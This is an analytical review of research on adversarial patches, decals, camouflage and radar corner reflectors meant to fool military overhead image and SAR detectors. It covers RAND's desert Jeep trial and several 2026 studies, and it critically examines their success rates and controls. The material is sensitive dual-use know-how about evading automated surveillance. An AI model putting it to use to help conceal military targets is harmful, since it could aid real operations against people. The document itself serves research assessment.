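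Their objective was close to the formula above, with added penalties for colours that a printer can't reproduce and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. RAND used a different version, from Lee and Kolter's *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019). It maximises the detector's loss rather than minimising its confidence. The loss rises when the detector misses real objects and also when it reports objects that aren't there. A patch can therefore succeed by making the detector report false objects where the patch is, which is a drawback if the aim is to hide.

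Lee and Kolter's results also show roughly how much physical constraints weaken an attack. A patch of fixed size in a fixed corner, with colour values that no screen or printer could show, cut a detector's mean average precision from 55.4% to 0.25%. A patch limited to reproducible colours, with random changes in size, position, angle and brightness, cut it to 13.8%. A copy on ordinary printer paper suppressed detections in a live webcam feed, but had less effect on objects farther away.

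### What knowledge of the detector was worth

In the digital experiment described earlier, an attacker with full knowledge of the model cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%, and one with no knowledge cut it to 18%. Zhang and colleagues also tried to make stolen knowledge useless. In one defence, the owner splits the training data into three parts, trains a separate model on each, uses one and keeps the others in reserve in case it is stolen. This resembles the "battle reserve" that the National Academies suggested. It worked badly because a model trained on a third of the data was weaker, and an attacker with no knowledge of it could cut its accuracy to between 10% and 12%. After a theft, switching to a reserve model would therefore give the owner 2 to 4 points more accuracy under attack than the 8% of a fully trained model whose weights had been stolen. Before a theft, accuracy under attack would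 be 6 to 8 points lower than with a single model trained on all the data. A reserve model with a different design and all of the data might avoid this loss, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

Their other defence scrambled each image's pixels in a way that an attacker would struggle to copy. It made the attacks much less effective regardless of how much the attacker knew, but it lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

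### The Jeep and the detectors

The desert property had cabins, a garage, Joshua trees and scattered rubble. A professional drone photographer filmed the Jeep from heights of 0 to 400 feet. The team's technical paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), reports 22 video sequences, with the drone at 400 feet for most of the footage. The main patches were 4-foot (1.2-metre) squares of matte paper. The researchers attached patches to the Jeep in some sequences and laid them along its route in others.

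Zhang and colleagues describe three detectors, all built on a common design called Faster R-CNN. One was trained on satellite images, one on aircraft photographs of cars, and one on drone images of a Humvee in a desert. The attacker had complete knowledge of all three. Hartnett and colleagues also included a fourth detector that had not been trained on overhead images and found almost nothing in them, even without an attack.

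The researchers first pasted the patches digitally into test images of the same kind as each detector's training images. The table gives results for the larger of two patch sizes. Recall, the share of real objects found, is averaged over several thresholds for how closely the detector's box must fit the object.

| Detector's training images | Precision score, no patch | Precision score, random pattern | Precision score, calculated patch | Recall, no patch | Recall, calculated patch |
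|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Aircraft | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Drone | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Zhang and colleagues write that these digital attacks reduced detection rates to nearly zero. This is accurate for the aircraft detector, although the random pattern shows that some of its loss came from covering part of the picture. The satellite detector was already very poor, scoring 0.05 compared with 0.28 for the winner of a public competition on the same kind of images.

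The drone detector's precision score collapsed while its recall hardly changed, because the patch filled the images with false reports but the detector still found most of the Humvees. This measure of recall counts even low-confidence detections, so a system with a strict threshold would have missed more Humvees, and in some images the patch did suppress the Humvee. Still, quite often an analyst would have found a correct box among the many wrong ones. The patch would therefore hide an army's launcher much less well than "nearly zero" suggests.

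### One field test, two descriptions

The two RAND publications differ on how badly the printed patches failed. According to Zhang and colleagues, the patches prevented the detectors from drawing a correct box around the Jeep when viewed from a height of about 100 feet, but had no effect from greater heights. In their example, the detector reported the Jeep as two objects. Hartnett and colleagues write that they found no frame in which the patches worked as intended.

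The difference probably comes from what each publication counts as an effect. Hartnett and colleagues expected a working patch to attract false reports and suppress detections of nearby objects, as it had done digitally. Splitting the Jeep into two boxes doesn't meet that standard, but it does change the detector's output, and Zhang and colleagues counted it. The stricter standard is better for judging hiding, because an analyst who sees two boxes on one Jeep still knows where to look.

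Hartnett and colleagues attached the patch to the Jeep for convenience, so that it would pass through many different backgrounds. This was not a good way to hide the Jeep. They acknowledge that even if this kind of patch had suppressed detection of the Jeep, it would have produced false reports in the same place.

### Why scale and viewing angle defeated the patches

The failure could have come from bad printing or a programming mistake, so the researchers checked. When they photographed the printed patches close up with a phone, one of the detectors reported many objects that weren't there. It reported none in a photograph of a blank wall. Patches pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked, so the printing and the desert background were not enough to explain the failure. But when the researchers used a phone to photograph the Jeep with several patches attached, the false reports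 on the patches disappeared. They suspect the change in scale was the main cause, with lighting as another possibility. On the day of filming, strong sun caused glare, and the Jeep threw up dust and passed behind trees.

The patch's dimensions support their suspicion. The satellite images had pixels 30 centimetres wide, so a patch of 160 by 160 pixels represents a square 48 metres across, about ten times the length of a Jeep. The printed patch was 1.2 metres across, around a quarter of the Jeep's length. The attacker had therefore optimised the patch at roughly forty times its printed size. In an example from Hartnett and colleagues, shrinking a digital patch to 89.5% of its size cancelled its effect completely.

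TNO researchers calculated an overlay for thermal images that worked at seven distances besides the one they designed it for. But they added it to the recorded frames, so it stayed the same size when the vehicles appeared larger or smaller, whereas a printed patch would change size in the image along with the vehicle.

The camera also captures less detail from higher up. The RAND publications don't give the drone camera's field of view, so the figures here assume that each frame covered a strip of ground 1.5 times as wide as the drone's height. At 100 feet, the frame's 1,920 pixels would span 150 feet, and a 4-foot patch would be 51 pixels wide. At 400 feet, the patch would be 13 pixels wide. If the printed pattern is a grid of 160 by 160 coloured cells, each pixel would average a block of about 3 by 3 cells at 100 feet and more than 12 by 12 at 400 feet. At 400 feet, this averaging would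 remove most of the calculated pattern and leave a small blur of mixed colours.

A patch on a roof also looks flatter when seen from the side. Zhang and colleagues describe a plausible real operation in which the aircraft flies at 25,000 feet, 250 kilometres away. The line of sight is then less than 2 degrees from horizontal, so a flat patch 4 feet long would look about an inch and a half high.

From these results, Zhang and colleagues infer that a patch would plausibly have to be at least the size of a football field, which would rule it out for anything that moves. That estimate depends heavily on the camera. If a 4-foot patch stops working above 100 feet, it would have to be 1,000 feet wide to fool the same camera from directly overhead at 25,000 feet. But an aircraft at that height would normally carry a much longer lens, and a lens that makes the vehicle 250 times larger in the image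 enlarges the patch equally. The 100-foot limit therefore applies only to one drone camera and one set of patches. The number of pixels the patch covers would be a more general measure.

The RAND researchers' recommendation that defenders run the detector on each image at several sizes is better supported, since a patch that works at one size is unlikely to work at all of them. They did not test this defence against a patch designed to work at several sizes at once.

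### How much the test tells us about the method

Expectation over transformation was meant to solve these problems, but Hartnett and colleagues applied it to only one patch, which they resized at random between half and double its original size. Even the smallest simulated version represented a square 24 metres across, about twenty times the width of the printed patch. They didn't simulate changes in angle or brightness, and they saw no improvement from the resizing. They acknowledge that fuller use of the technique might have helped.

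Du and colleagues got a very different result at about the same time. They filmed printed roof patches about as large as RAND's (1.19 by 0.84 metres) from heights of 40 and 60 metres (130 and 200 feet), well above RAND's 100-foot limit. They report that their patches, including some laid on the ground around a car, reduced the detector's scores by 25% to 85%, though the largest average reduction in their table is 80%.

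The most likely reason is that Du and colleagues calculated their patches at the right size. They used photographs taken at the same two places and from the same heights as the later test, and pasted in each patch at roughly its real size. They also varied its rotation, brightness and contrast. An army defending a fixed site might be able to photograph it in the same way, but would still have to guess which camera the enemy would use and at what height.

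A detector can still find a car after its score drops. The least affected car kept 75% of its original score, so if it started at 0.9, it would have ended at about 0.67, above the detector's threshold of 0.5. Some of the reduction may also have been unrelated to the calculated pattern. In the digital tests, random patterns on car roofs lowered scores by 29% at one site and 51% at the other. The physical test compared cars carrying calculated patches with bare cars, not with cars carrying printed random patterns.

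Together, the two experiments suggest that printed patches can affect an overhead detector when the attacker knows the detector, the place and the viewing distance. RAND's attacker knew the detector's weights, but that did not make up for preparing for the wrong distance.

### One correct detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a patch would fail to hide a moving vehicle even if it nearly always worked. Suppose that it defeats the detector in 99% of frames and that the video has 30 frames per second. The detector then finds the vehicle in one frame out of 100 on average, and

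100 frames ÷ 30 frames per second ≈ 3.3 seconds

On this estimate, the vehicle has only a 5% chance of going undetected for 10 seconds of video, or 300 frames (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The detector would find it about 18 times a minute, which Zhang and colleagues consider enough for a clever algorithm to track the vehicle accurately.

The estimate assumes, according to a note in their report, that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. This is unlikely in video, because two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show the same vehicle from almost the same angle in the same light. A patch that defeats the detector in one frame will probably defeat it in the next. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) makes this argument about ordinary missed detections, which it attributes mainly to lasting features of the object and its surroundings. *Control Analysis and Design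 for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) likewise models missed detections as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends on the current one.

A simple version of such a model shows how much the assumption matters. In this version, the detector still finds the vehicle in 1% of frames overall, but in unbroken spells that last one second on average, perhaps when the drone passes through an angle where the patch works poorly. The hidden spells between them must then average 99 seconds, and the chance of staying undetected for 10 seconds rises from 5% to about 90%. The one-second average is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure for a patch with a 99% success rate, because RAND's test included no such patch.

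Correlation also helps the defender in one respect, because thirty detections in a row show where a vehicle is and which way it is heading, whereas a single detection could easily be a mistake. At 30 miles per hour, a Jeep travels almost 150 feet in 3.3 seconds, and the tracking software would have to determine whether two isolated detections that far apart belong to the same vehicle. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this with a tracker. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), a study of self-driving cars, found that attacks on the detector alone needed a success rate above 98% to affect tracking, more than any existing attack could achieve. This supports RAND's general point that trackers tolerate many missed frames. But the hypothetical 99% is just above that level, so tracks may start to break there.

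The estimate also applies only to continuous video. Zhang and colleagues treat video and still images as practically equivalent because detectors process video frame by frame. That is reasonable for a single frame, but a detector gets only one chance when a satellite takes one picture, compared with 30 every second in video.

### Limits of the RAND study

Hartnett and colleagues tested one attack method on one vehicle at one site, using detectors that each took one to eight hours to train on a single graphics processor. They judged some results by looking at example frames and published no count of how often the detectors found the Jeep with and without patches. They caution that they don't claim every physical attack would fail against every overhead detector.

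The 2022 report also examined only hiding and left decoys for later work, although a patch that fills an image with false detections might be more useful for wasting analysts' time than for concealment. Zhang and colleagues conclude that older methods of hiding are cheaper and often more effective. For cameras, they argue this without having measured it, because no Jeep in the field test wore netting or ordinary camouflage paint.

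RAND's conclusion that such patches pose little operational risk is therefore best read as a judgement about the methods of 2021. Researchers have since tested it with newer patterns. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, for example, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) accounted for the limits of the printer, the vehicle's roof and the camera from the start when calculating their patterns.

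## Printed decals for aerial cameras in 2026 experiments

RAND's patches failed outdoors partly because the researchers had calculated them at the wrong size. In a September 2026 paper, Shrestha and colleagues designed printed decals with such physical limits in mind, but the decals still didn't fool a detector in a small test on model vehicles. Other researchers reported in 2026 that patterns covering a whole model car, or a person's clothes, work well.

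### What a pattern loses between the computer and the camera

A screen can show colours that ink cannot. Designers usually handle this by penalising colours missing from a standard list, but Shrestha and colleagues measured their own printer instead. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared the scan with the original. The printed colours were 46% less vivid on average.

A second limit is that a decal has to lie on one flat panel of the vehicle. Software can paste a pattern across a truck's cab, the gap behind it and the cargo bed, but nobody could attach a real decal that way. The main decals in this study were squares two metres wide.

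The third limit is detail. Shrestha and colleagues calculate how many elements of the pattern fall within one pixel of the aerial image:

ρ = Rg/s

R is the number of elements across the pattern, g is the width of ground that one pixel covers, and s is the width of the decal. With 256 elements, 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel and a two-metre decal,

ρ = 256 × 0.056 / 2.0 ≈ 7.2

Each pixel therefore averages a block of about 7 by 7 elements. The decal is about 36 pixels across (2.0 / 0.056), so the camera records it with about 1,300 pixels, although the designer's grid contains 65,536 elements. A camera needs at least two pixels to show a dark stripe next to a light one, so stripes much narrower than 5.6 centimetres blur into their neighbours.

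The value of ρ depends partly on the designer's choice of grid, because halving the number of elements would halve it without showing the camera any more detail. The decal's width of 36 pixels is a firmer limit, since it changes only with the size of the decal, the height of the aircraft or the lens. The simulated camera in this study covers 5.6 centimetres per pixel from about 40 metres up. The same decal would be 71 pixels wide from 20 metres and 24 pixels wide from 60 metres.

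Shrestha and colleagues blurred the pattern during the calculation so that the software could not rely on detail the camera would lose. The blurring, the colour limits and a requirement to resemble an ordinary cargo marking reduced the number of values the software could adjust from 196,608 to 1,386. These limits made the decal much less effective in simulation. Seen from nearly overhead, a two-metre decal with no limits defeated one model in 56% of cases, while a decal with all the limits did so in 22%, despite having twice as many optimisation steps.

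Using the printer's real colours did not always make decals less effective. Shrestha and colleagues compared decals that shared seventeen recorded settings and differed only in their colours. The measured colours worked better than an idealised set against three of the models, worse against three others, and made no clear difference against the rest. The cause is unknown, but tests of eleven more decals ruled out both the printer's duller colours and its smaller number of colours as explanations. Three palettes with random hues, but the same number of colours and similar lightness and vividness, succeeded in 3.5% to 13.6% of cases.

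### Thirteen test conditions and a control of equal size

Shrestha and colleagues ran their main experiment in a simulated city. They placed the decals on three vehicles that they had not used when calculating the decals, and rendered 2,534 views from heights of 19 to 63 metres. They tested four detectors and seven segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. One segmentation model takes a text prompt describing what to find, and the researchers tested it with three prompts, making thirteen test conditions in total. The attacker had full knowledge of one detector and one segmentation model.

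The researchers counted a decal as successful only if the model detected the vehicle without the decal and missed it with the decal on. As a control, they also placed an ordinary cargo marking of the same size on the same vehicles to measure how often a model misses a vehicle simply because something is lying on it.

| Detector | Success of the calculated decal | Success of the ordinary marking |
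|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet (known to the attacker) | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| FCOS | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| YOLOv8n | 4.1% | 3.7% |

The calculated decal performed only slightly better than the ordinary one. Shrestha and colleagues write that the mere presence of an object explains between half and nine tenths of the raw success against detectors, although their figures for Faster R-CNN put the lower end nearer a third. Even so, the raw success rate alone greatly overstates what the calculation achieved.

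Some segmentation models were more vulnerable. The decal defeated DeepLabv3 in 77% of cases, compared with 17% for the ordinary marking, although this model detected only 27% of the bare vehicles. The decal succeeded in 2% to 19% of cases against the five other models that needed no text prompt.

From nearly overhead, the decal defeated the segmentation model known to the attacker in 69% of cases when the camera was below 30 metres but in only 4% when it was above 50 metres, as expected from the detail limit. The success rate also fell from 29% for views within 10 degrees of vertical to zero for views beyond 60 degrees.

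The largest loss, though, may have come from requiring one decal to work on every vehicle from every position. When the researchers calculated a separate decal for each of 24 overhead images, all 24 decals succeeded, even with the printing limits in force. On the same images, the general-purpose printable decal succeeded in 42% of cases, and a general-purpose decal without the printing limits succeeded in 58%. Removing the limits helped much less than knowing the exact image in advance, and an attacker will rarely know it.

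### What 21 failures can show

For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues printed the decal and took 24 pairs of photographs of two die-cast model vehicles, with and without it. A one-twentieth-scale model photographed from one twentieth of the distance fills the same number of pixels as the real vehicle, so they could convert each distance into an equivalent height. In 21 pairs, this height was between 21 and 49 metres, within the simulated range. RetinaNet detected the vehicle in all 21 pairs, both with and without the decal.

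Zero successes do not prove a success rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − p)²¹. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.133

This is a 95% upper bound. It is good evidence that the decal doesn't usually work under these conditions, because a decal that worked half the time would have only about a one in two million chance of failing 21 times in a row. It doesn't show that the decal never works or that printing weakened it. Shrestha and colleagues give a simulated success rate of 0.121 for views from nearly overhead, which is below the bound, and at that rate 21 straight failures would happen about 7% of the time.

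None of the paper's tables shows where the 0.121 comes from. Across all simulated views, the success rate against RetinaNet was 0.051. A decal with that success rate would fail 21 times in a row about a third of the time, so the physical test was too small to reliably detect the effect that the simulation predicted for this detector.

The bound also treats the 21 pairs as independent trials, but they came from only seven camera positions. If the result depends mainly on the position, there were effectively seven trials, and the same calculation gives a bound of 0.35.

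The decal succeeded once, at an equivalent height below the simulated range, where the detector's score for the vehicle fell from 0.570 to 0.356. Shrestha and colleagues left this pair out of the bound because of its height. The result fits the simulated pattern of greater success at close range, but one case is too few to estimate a success rate.

They estimate that a conclusive test would need around 100 pairs. A hundred failures would lower the bound to 3%, but that bound would still apply only to model vehicles photographed indoors and on a driveway. They warn against citing their bound as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

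### On the roof or around the car

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared three placements for a pattern: a rectangle on the car's roof, three long strips on the ground around the car, and two strips on either side of it. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector, a version of YOLOv3 trained on overhead images of cars.

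They used two measures. The first, for digital tests, is the average objectness reduction rate. Objectness is the detector's confidence that a box contains an object of any kind. For each car, the software calculates

(score before − score after) / score before

and then averages the results. If the pattern lowers one car's score from 0.9 to 0.45 and another's from 0.6 to 0.15, the reductions are 50% and 75%, and the average is 62.5%. A higher figure means a stronger attack.

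This measure requires the same image with and without the pattern, which is hard to arrange outdoors. For printed patterns, Woo and Lee therefore use the objectness score ratio, which is the car's average score in video frames with the pattern divided by its average score in frames without it. A ratio of 0.25 means the car's average score fell to a quarter of its usual level, so here a lower figure means a stronger attack.

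| Position | Digital reduction, calculated pattern | Digital reduction, random pattern | Score ratio when printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 72.6% | 29.1% | 0.20 to 0.34 |
| Around the car | 85.5% | 20.7% | 0.43 and 0.75 |
| On both sides | 67.4% | 15.7% | Not tested |

The strips around the car worked best in the digital test, but the roof pattern worked best when printed. Subtracting the ratio from one gives a rough comparison between the two measures. The printed roof pattern lowered scores by 66% to 80%, about as much as in the digital test. The printed strips lowered them by only 25% and 57%.

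Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on an exact arrangement of car, pattern and background. Software puts the strips in the right place every time, but on a real street the car may stand slightly to one side, a shadow may fall across a strip, or the car may hide part of it from an angled camera. A roof pattern moves with the car and stays in view. The dimensions support this explanation. If a driver parks 20 centimetres off, a strip is out of place by its full width, while the same error would be about a quarter of the roof pattern's shorter side. The simulated views used to calculate the patterns varied in size and rotation but apparently not in sideways position. Nobody has tested the explanation by moving the strips.

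There is also less evidence for the change in ranking than the paper's title suggests. Woo and Lee describe the printing and filming as part of their study, but they credit the table of printed results to Du and colleagues, and all eleven values and the frame counts match that earlier trial. They therefore add a second digital experiment but no second physical one. In the original trial, only two cars stood among the strips, both parked in the sun, and the roof pattern worked better than the strips on both.

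Shrestha and colleagues cite Woo and Lee as independent evidence that printed patterns lose much of their strength, and Du and colleagues as evidence that such patterns carry over to the real world. Both claims rest on the same video footage.

The digital ranking also depends on the measure. The roof pattern reduced average precision from 56% to 6.0%, and the strips around the car reduced it to 7.5%, so by that measure the roof pattern was already slightly more effective before printing.

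### Covering part of a car

A pattern hides whatever it covers, including the windows, edges and roof lines that a detector may use to recognise a car. In Woo and Lee's digital test, a random pattern on the roof lowered average precision from 56% to 20%, and the calculated pattern lowered it to 6%. The random pattern therefore accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost. Woo and Lee conclude that the calculated design, rather than simple covering, caused most of the effect. This holds for the detector's confidence, which fell by 29% with the random pattern and 73% with the calculated one, but not for its average precision.

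The measured benefit of calculating the decal's pattern also depends on the control. Against the segmentation model known to the attacker, Shrestha and colleagues' decal succeeded in 12.7% of cases, a plain grey square of the same size in 8.2%, and the ordinary cargo marking in 0.1%. The calculation therefore added only 4.5 percentage points over the square, although a comparison with the cargo marking alone would suggest that it accounted for almost all of the decal's success.

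Covering part of an object can also make it easier to find. The same model tended to miss much of a box truck's large, featureless roof. When the researchers put a grey square there, the model outlined the truck more accurately in 96% of the images, presumably because the square gave it a feature to detect. Covering part of a vehicle might therefore help or hinder the enemy's software, depending on the vehicle and the model.

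### Camouflage over a whole car or a whole person

Other 2026 studies covered the entire object. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated a pattern for the full surface of a car, using four detectors of different designs at once. Detectors often respond to different features, so a change that fools one may help another detect the car. The researchers' method adjusts these conflicting changes so that they roughly agree. They then printed the pattern on film and wrapped it around a 1:18 model car, about 25 centimetres long.

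Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%. In the physical test, attacks succeeded in 66% of cases against the four detectors used in the calculation, and in 71% to 73% against detectors the attacker had not used. These rates were about 10 percentage points lower than in simulation, which they attribute mainly to differences between the simulated scenes and the real ones.

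In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain this gap more fully for vehicle camouflage. Simulators often simplify light and materials, so a pattern may exploit shading that does not occur outdoors. A pattern optimised for the average view, as in expectation over transformation, can also fail badly at particular combinations of angle, distance and light. Their method searches for these combinations and focuses on improving the pattern's performance there. In physical tests, they report that the detector's average precision was 6.12% lower than with the best competing camouflage. This result shows an improvement over rival patterns, but does not measure how often a detector would miss the car.

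Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) received funding from the US Army's research laboratory for *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*. They trained an image generator to recolour a vehicle so that it resembles its surroundings or something common in the scene, such as trees, while lowering a detector's confidence. On aerial photographs with 12.5 centimetres of ground per pixel, camouflage that matched the surroundings reduced one detector's average precision from 98% to 18%. At this resolution, a car 4.5 metres long spans 36 pixels, as many as Shrestha and colleagues' decal alone.

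Fang and colleagues used light instead of paint in their physical test. They photographed 3D-printed models, calculated camouflage for each photograph and projected it back onto the model. The detector's confidence dropped clearly with the camouflage but hardly changed when they projected an ordinary car's appearance, so the projector probably didn't cause the drop. They show examples of the drop but don't give a success rate in the main text. The attacker also had an unusual advantage, because they calculated the camouflage from a photograph of the scene the camera would record. They acknowledge that their method doesn't model changes of viewpoint, which a painted vehicle would have to withstand.

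Clothing is harder to design for than a car because it folds and stretches as the wearer moves. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) printed a pattern in military-style colours on a long-sleeved shirt and trousers, and filmed the wearer from a drone. In digital tests, the pattern hid the person from the detector it was designed for in 93% of cases, and from seven others in 40% to 96%. Without training at several apparent sizes, the 93% rate fell to 59%. They published the success rates for the drone footage only as a chart.

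Yan and colleagues count every frame in which the detector misses the person as a success, and they describe no comparison with plain clothes. If a detector would miss someone in ordinary clothes in 20% of frames, a useless pattern would score 20%. The simulated camera pointed only 2 to 18 degrees below the horizontal, so the wearer appeared almost as they would to someone on the ground. A pattern designed for that view may do little against a drone directly overhead.

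### Comparing the physical tests

| Test | Object and pattern | View | Attacker's knowledge of the detector | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Real cars, pattern on the roof | Overhead, from 40 and 60 metres | Full | Bare cars | Scores 25% to 80% lower |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Die-cast models, decal on one panel | Overhead, equivalent to 21 to 49 metres | Full | Bare models | 0 successes in 21 |
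| Liu and colleagues | 1:18 model car, whole body | Various angles and distances | Full for four detectors, none for the others | Bare model | 66% to 73% success |
| Fang and colleagues | 3D-printed models, whole body | Phone photographs | Full | Projected image of an ordinary car | Clear drop in confidence, no rate given |
| Yan and colleagues | Person, shirt and trousers | Drone, various angles and distances | Full for one detector of five | Nothing described | Rates in a chart only |

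Differences in what the attackers knew about the detectors explain little of the disagreement. Shrestha and colleagues' decal failed even against a detector it was designed for, and Liu and colleagues' camouflage did slightly better against detectors it was not designed for.

The amount of the object covered probably explains more. In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues' decal made the segmentation model lose 11% of the vehicle's visible pixels beneath the decal but only 2% elsewhere. If a general-purpose pattern works mainly on the area it covers, a pattern over the doors, bonnet and roof should do much better than one on a single panel. Closer cameras probably helped too. Liu and colleagues designed their pattern for cameras 5 to 40 metres away, and a camera at 5 metres captures far more detail of a car than a drone at 50 metres does. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how the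 pattern would perform against a high-flying aircraft.

The trial by Du and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the failure on die-cast models, because its roof patterns were smaller than a two-metre decal and worked from similar heights. Scoring explains part of the difference, since Du and colleagues measure any drop in a car's score, whereas Shrestha and colleagues count a success only when the detector misses the car. But scoring can't explain all of it, because the average score in the die-cast test fell by only 0.024, mostly from one camera position. A more likely reason is that Du and colleagues designed their patterns for the test sites, while the decal in the die-cast test had to work on any vehicle anywhere. The detectors also differed, and no one has tried both patterns on the same detector.

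The three tests by Du, Shrestha, Liu and their colleagues compared the printed pattern only with a bare vehicle. They therefore can't show whether a calculated pattern hides a vehicle better than a tarpaulin of the same size, which an army would also want to know.

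## Reflectors in radar images and altered speech in radio intercepts

A printed pattern that hides a truck from a camera may do nothing against radar. In RAND's imagined contest, the searching side also had synthetic aperture radar (SAR) and radio receivers, so Zhang and colleagues tested ways of deceiving those too. They did most of this work on a computer, with no field test like the desert trial. But in the speech test, unlike the Jeep test, they compared a calculated attack with crude methods that need no knowledge of the enemy's software.

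### How SAR builds an image

An ordinary radar measures distance well, from the delay between pulse and echo, but measures direction poorly because its beam spreads. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulates a radar with a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, 5 kilometres from its target. With a one-metre antenna, the beam would be about 156 metres wide at the target, so two trucks parked side by side would produce a single echo.

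SAR solves this by moving. As the aircraft flies past, its distance to each point on the ground changes slightly from pulse to pulse, and so does the phase of the echo, meaning where the returning wave is in its cycle of peaks and troughs. Each point produces its own sequence of phases. To find the brightness of a point x, the software adds up the echoes after undoing the phases that x would have produced:

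I(x) = Σ sₙ · exp(4πi·Rₙ(x)/λ)

Here sₙ is the echo of pulse n at the delay that matches x, Rₙ(x) is the distance from the aircraft to x at that moment, and λ is the wavelength. Echoes from x line up and add, while echoes from elsewhere mostly cancel.

This radar would have to collect echoes along about 260 metres of flight path (0.031 × 5,000 / 0.6) to separate points 30 centimetres apart. At the simulated speed and pulse rate, that takes about 5 seconds and 6,200 pulses. If each echo has a strength of 1, echoes that are in phase add to 6,200, while echoes with random phases typically add to about 79, the square root of 6,200.

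### Why corners are bright and paint hardly matters

Calm water and smooth roads look dark in a SAR image because they reflect the radar pulse away from the aircraft. A corner reflects the pulse back to the radar. When three metal plates meet at right angles, each plate reverses one component of the pulse's direction, so a pulse travelling along (a, b, c) leaves along (−a, −b, −c). Vehicles have many accidental corners, for example where a turret meets a hull.

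A corner reflector is a set of three such plates. Its radar cross section, the usual measure of how large an object appears to a radar, is approximately

σ = 12πa⁴/λ²

for square plates with edges of length a, seen from the best angle. One-foot plates and a 2.5-centimetre wavelength give about 520 square metres, close to the 500 that Zhang and colleagues quote. A metal sphere would have to be about 25 metres across to return as strong an echo. One reflector covers only about a quarter of the compass, so covering every direction takes at least four.

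Ordinary paint has little effect on how a vehicle appears in a radar image. A coat of paint is a fraction of a millimetre thick and doesn't conduct electricity, so most of a three-centimetre wave passes through it and reflects off the steel underneath. A tank painted green and one painted in a calculated pattern would look almost the same to radar. Radar-absorbing paint exists, but Zhang and colleagues consider it too expensive to be likely on ground vehicles.

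### RAND's simulated reflectors

Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on radar images of ten types of military vehicle, pasted into larger radar scenes. They then calculated what a one-foot reflector would add to the image, without building or deploying one.

They scored the detector by mean average precision. The software ranks all reports of one vehicle type by confidence and notes, at each correct report, what share of the reports so far are correct. If a scene contains two T-72 tanks and the detector makes three T-72 reports, of which the first and third are correct, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3. The average precision is the mean of these, 83%. A missed tank would count as zero. The final score is the mean over all ten vehicle types.

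The detector scored 57% without reflectors and 32% with a reflector at the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors placed at random in the scene left the score at 57%. When the researchers retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, it scored 56%.

A detection counted as correct only if both the box and the vehicle type were right. The fall to 32% could therefore include many vehicles that the detector found but misidentified, which would be of little use to someone trying to hide a launcher. The retraining test again placed the reflectors at the centre of the vehicle, so the retrained detector may still fail when a crew moves them to one side.

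Random reflectors did not change the detector's score. If the detector had often mistaken lone reflectors for vehicles, the false reports would have lowered its score, so a single reflector is probably a poor decoy tank, at least against this detector.

Zhang and colleagues also tried every position for three reflectors in a few images to find the best arrangement. It put all three near one vehicle, and a soldier might have chosen it without a computer search.

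They think hiding a vehicle this way is a bad idea in any case. Bright spots in SAR images are usually man-made, and simple software can find them without a trained model. An analyst who notices one may send a camera to look at it. Lemeire and colleagues see less need for subtlety, because people find SAR images hard to read and leave much of the work to software. But bright points are among the easier things to notice in these images, and *SRAW-Attack* (2026) finds that effective changes to SAR images often have to be more visible than changes to ordinary photographs.

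### Reflectors on the Dnipro

Russian forces placed real radar reflectors in the Dnipro River near Kherson in July 2022, after Ukrainian rockets had damaged a road bridge and a rail bridge. According to The War Zone's *Russia Is Building ‘Ghost Bridges’ With Radar Reflectors In Ukraine*, SAR data appeared to show a pontoon bridge under construction beside the rail bridge. Optical satellite images showed no pontoon bridge, and sharper ones showed rows of pyramid-shaped reflectors.

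The reflectors clearly changed the radar image, but their purpose is uncertain. Reuters reported that the British military thought they were probably meant to hide the bridge from SAR and possibly from missile targeting equipment. But the rockets that had hit the bridges steer by GPS and inertial sensors, which reflectors don't affect. The War Zone suggests that Russia may have feared an improvised attack with radar-guided anti-ship missiles. There is no evidence that the reflectors diverted a weapon. They did attract attention, as Zhang and colleagues would have predicted, and journalists published pictures of them within days.

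Reflectors can alter a radar image of the ground, and small ones can also make a cheap decoy drone look like a larger aircraft on air-defence radar.

### Calculated reflectors since 2022

No published flight test has confirmed or refuted RAND's simulation. Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on SAR, and their own attack is also simulated. Their results challenge the idea that calculation adds little. They calculated positions and angles for four 30-centimetre reflectors on and around a vehicle, without assuming that the attacker knows where the radar will be. The reflectors made a classifier, which names the vehicle in a cropped image, give the wrong name in 69.1% of cases. Four reflectors at random positions, still facing four different ways, did so in 7.4%.

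Lemeire and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from weaknesses in the model rather than from the bright spots themselves. But their random reflectors could land anywhere in the scene, while the calculated ones in their worked example are all on or close to the vehicle. RAND's result suggests that closeness alone matters a great deal. A better control would be four reflectors that a soldier fixed to the vehicle without calculation.

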